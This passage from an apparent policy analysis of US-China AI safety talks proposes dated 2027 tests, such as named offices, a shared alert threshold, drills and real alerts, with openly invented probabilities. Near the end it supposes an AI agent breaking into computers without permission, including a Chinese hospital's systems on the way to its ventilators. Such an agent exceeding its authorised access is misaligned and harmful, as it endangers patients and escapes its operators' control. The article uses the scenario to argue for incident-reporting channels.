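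Its argument applies more to some aims than others. Agreeing on how to test a model for dangerous biological knowledge requires specialists on both sides who are allowed to talk to each other, while answering an emergency call overnight mostly requires a duty officer, an interpreter and a list of people to contact.

The delegation lists would show whether the problem is shrinking. The Asia Society suggests watching for Zeng Yi, who heads an AI safety institute in Beijing, on the Chinese team. CAISI staff on the American team would be a similar sign.

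### Dated tests for 2027

Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December 2026 at the G20 summit in Miami. Another statement that AI should stay under human control would add almost nothing. A date for the next AI session, with the names of the officials leading it, would be more useful. A better test of whether the talks can last may come after 10 January, if the trade truce lapses or a more hostile Congress pushes for tighter chip controls. If AI officials still met then, it would show that the talks don't depend on good relations between the presidents.

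The tests below are harder to pass with a press release alone. The probabilities are again invented, and the last two columns start from the 37 percent reached above.

| Test | Deadline | Chance of passing if substantive | Chance if performative | New estimate if passed | New estimate if failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both governments name the office that answers the channel | 31 March 2027 | 60% | 30% | 54% | 25% |
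| Both confirm a common threshold for sending an alert | 30 June 2027 | 50% | 15% | 66% | 26% |
| Large AI companies in both countries must report serious incidents to their national government | 30 September 2027 | 40% | 25% | 48% | 32% |
| The two offices hold a drill | 31 October 2027 | 35% | 5% | 80% | 29% |
| One government sends a real alert and the other answers | 31 December 2027, if a serious incident affects both countries | 50% | 5% | 85% | 24% |

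These estimates can't be multiplied together either. For example, a drill requires contacts, so an outsider who has already counted the drill should give no extra credit for the named offices.

For the first test, the governments needn't publish a phone number or an officer's name. It would be enough to know which agency answers, that someone is on duty at night, and that the person can reach a technical expert. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that the job would probably need dedicated technical staff. (The Asia Society lists him as an honorary fellow and draws on his work, so their similar views shouldn't count as two independent opinions.)

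The governments are most likely to find that they disagree about the threshold for an alert. Triolo would expect an alert when an AI agent gets into computers in either country without permission. Chan expects a focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental attack that shuts down a hospital. Triolo's threshold could produce many alerts a month, while Chan's might produce none for years. Sisson adds that anything affecting nuclear command systems should reach both leaders quickly. The governments may have good reasons to keep the exact threshold secret, but each could confirm that one exists and give an example of an incident that would cross it.

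Triolo also thinks each government must first require its own companies to report serious incidents, since it can't pass on a warning it never received. The ratio for this test is low because governments have many domestic reasons to make such rules. It would rise if the American and Chinese reporting forms required the same information.

In a useful drill, one office would send the other a report of an invented incident without notice, at an inconvenient hour, with one important fact missing. The governments could then publish how long the reply took and whether the receiving office asked for the missing fact.

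Only a real incident can show whether officials will use the channel when doing so is embarrassing. Kimmel recalls that when a Chinese balloon crossed the United States in 2023, the American defence secretary tried to call his counterpart on a crisis hotline, but the Chinese military didn't connect the call. If an AI alert also went unanswered, that would be much stronger evidence against the talks than a year with no alerts.

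An answer should also contain information the other side can use. For example, an American official might tell Beijing that an American company's AI agent had broken into a Chinese hospital's computers without anyone ordering it to, and identify the accounts it was using. If the hospital then locked those accounts before the agent reached the ventilators, the talks would have made patients safer.
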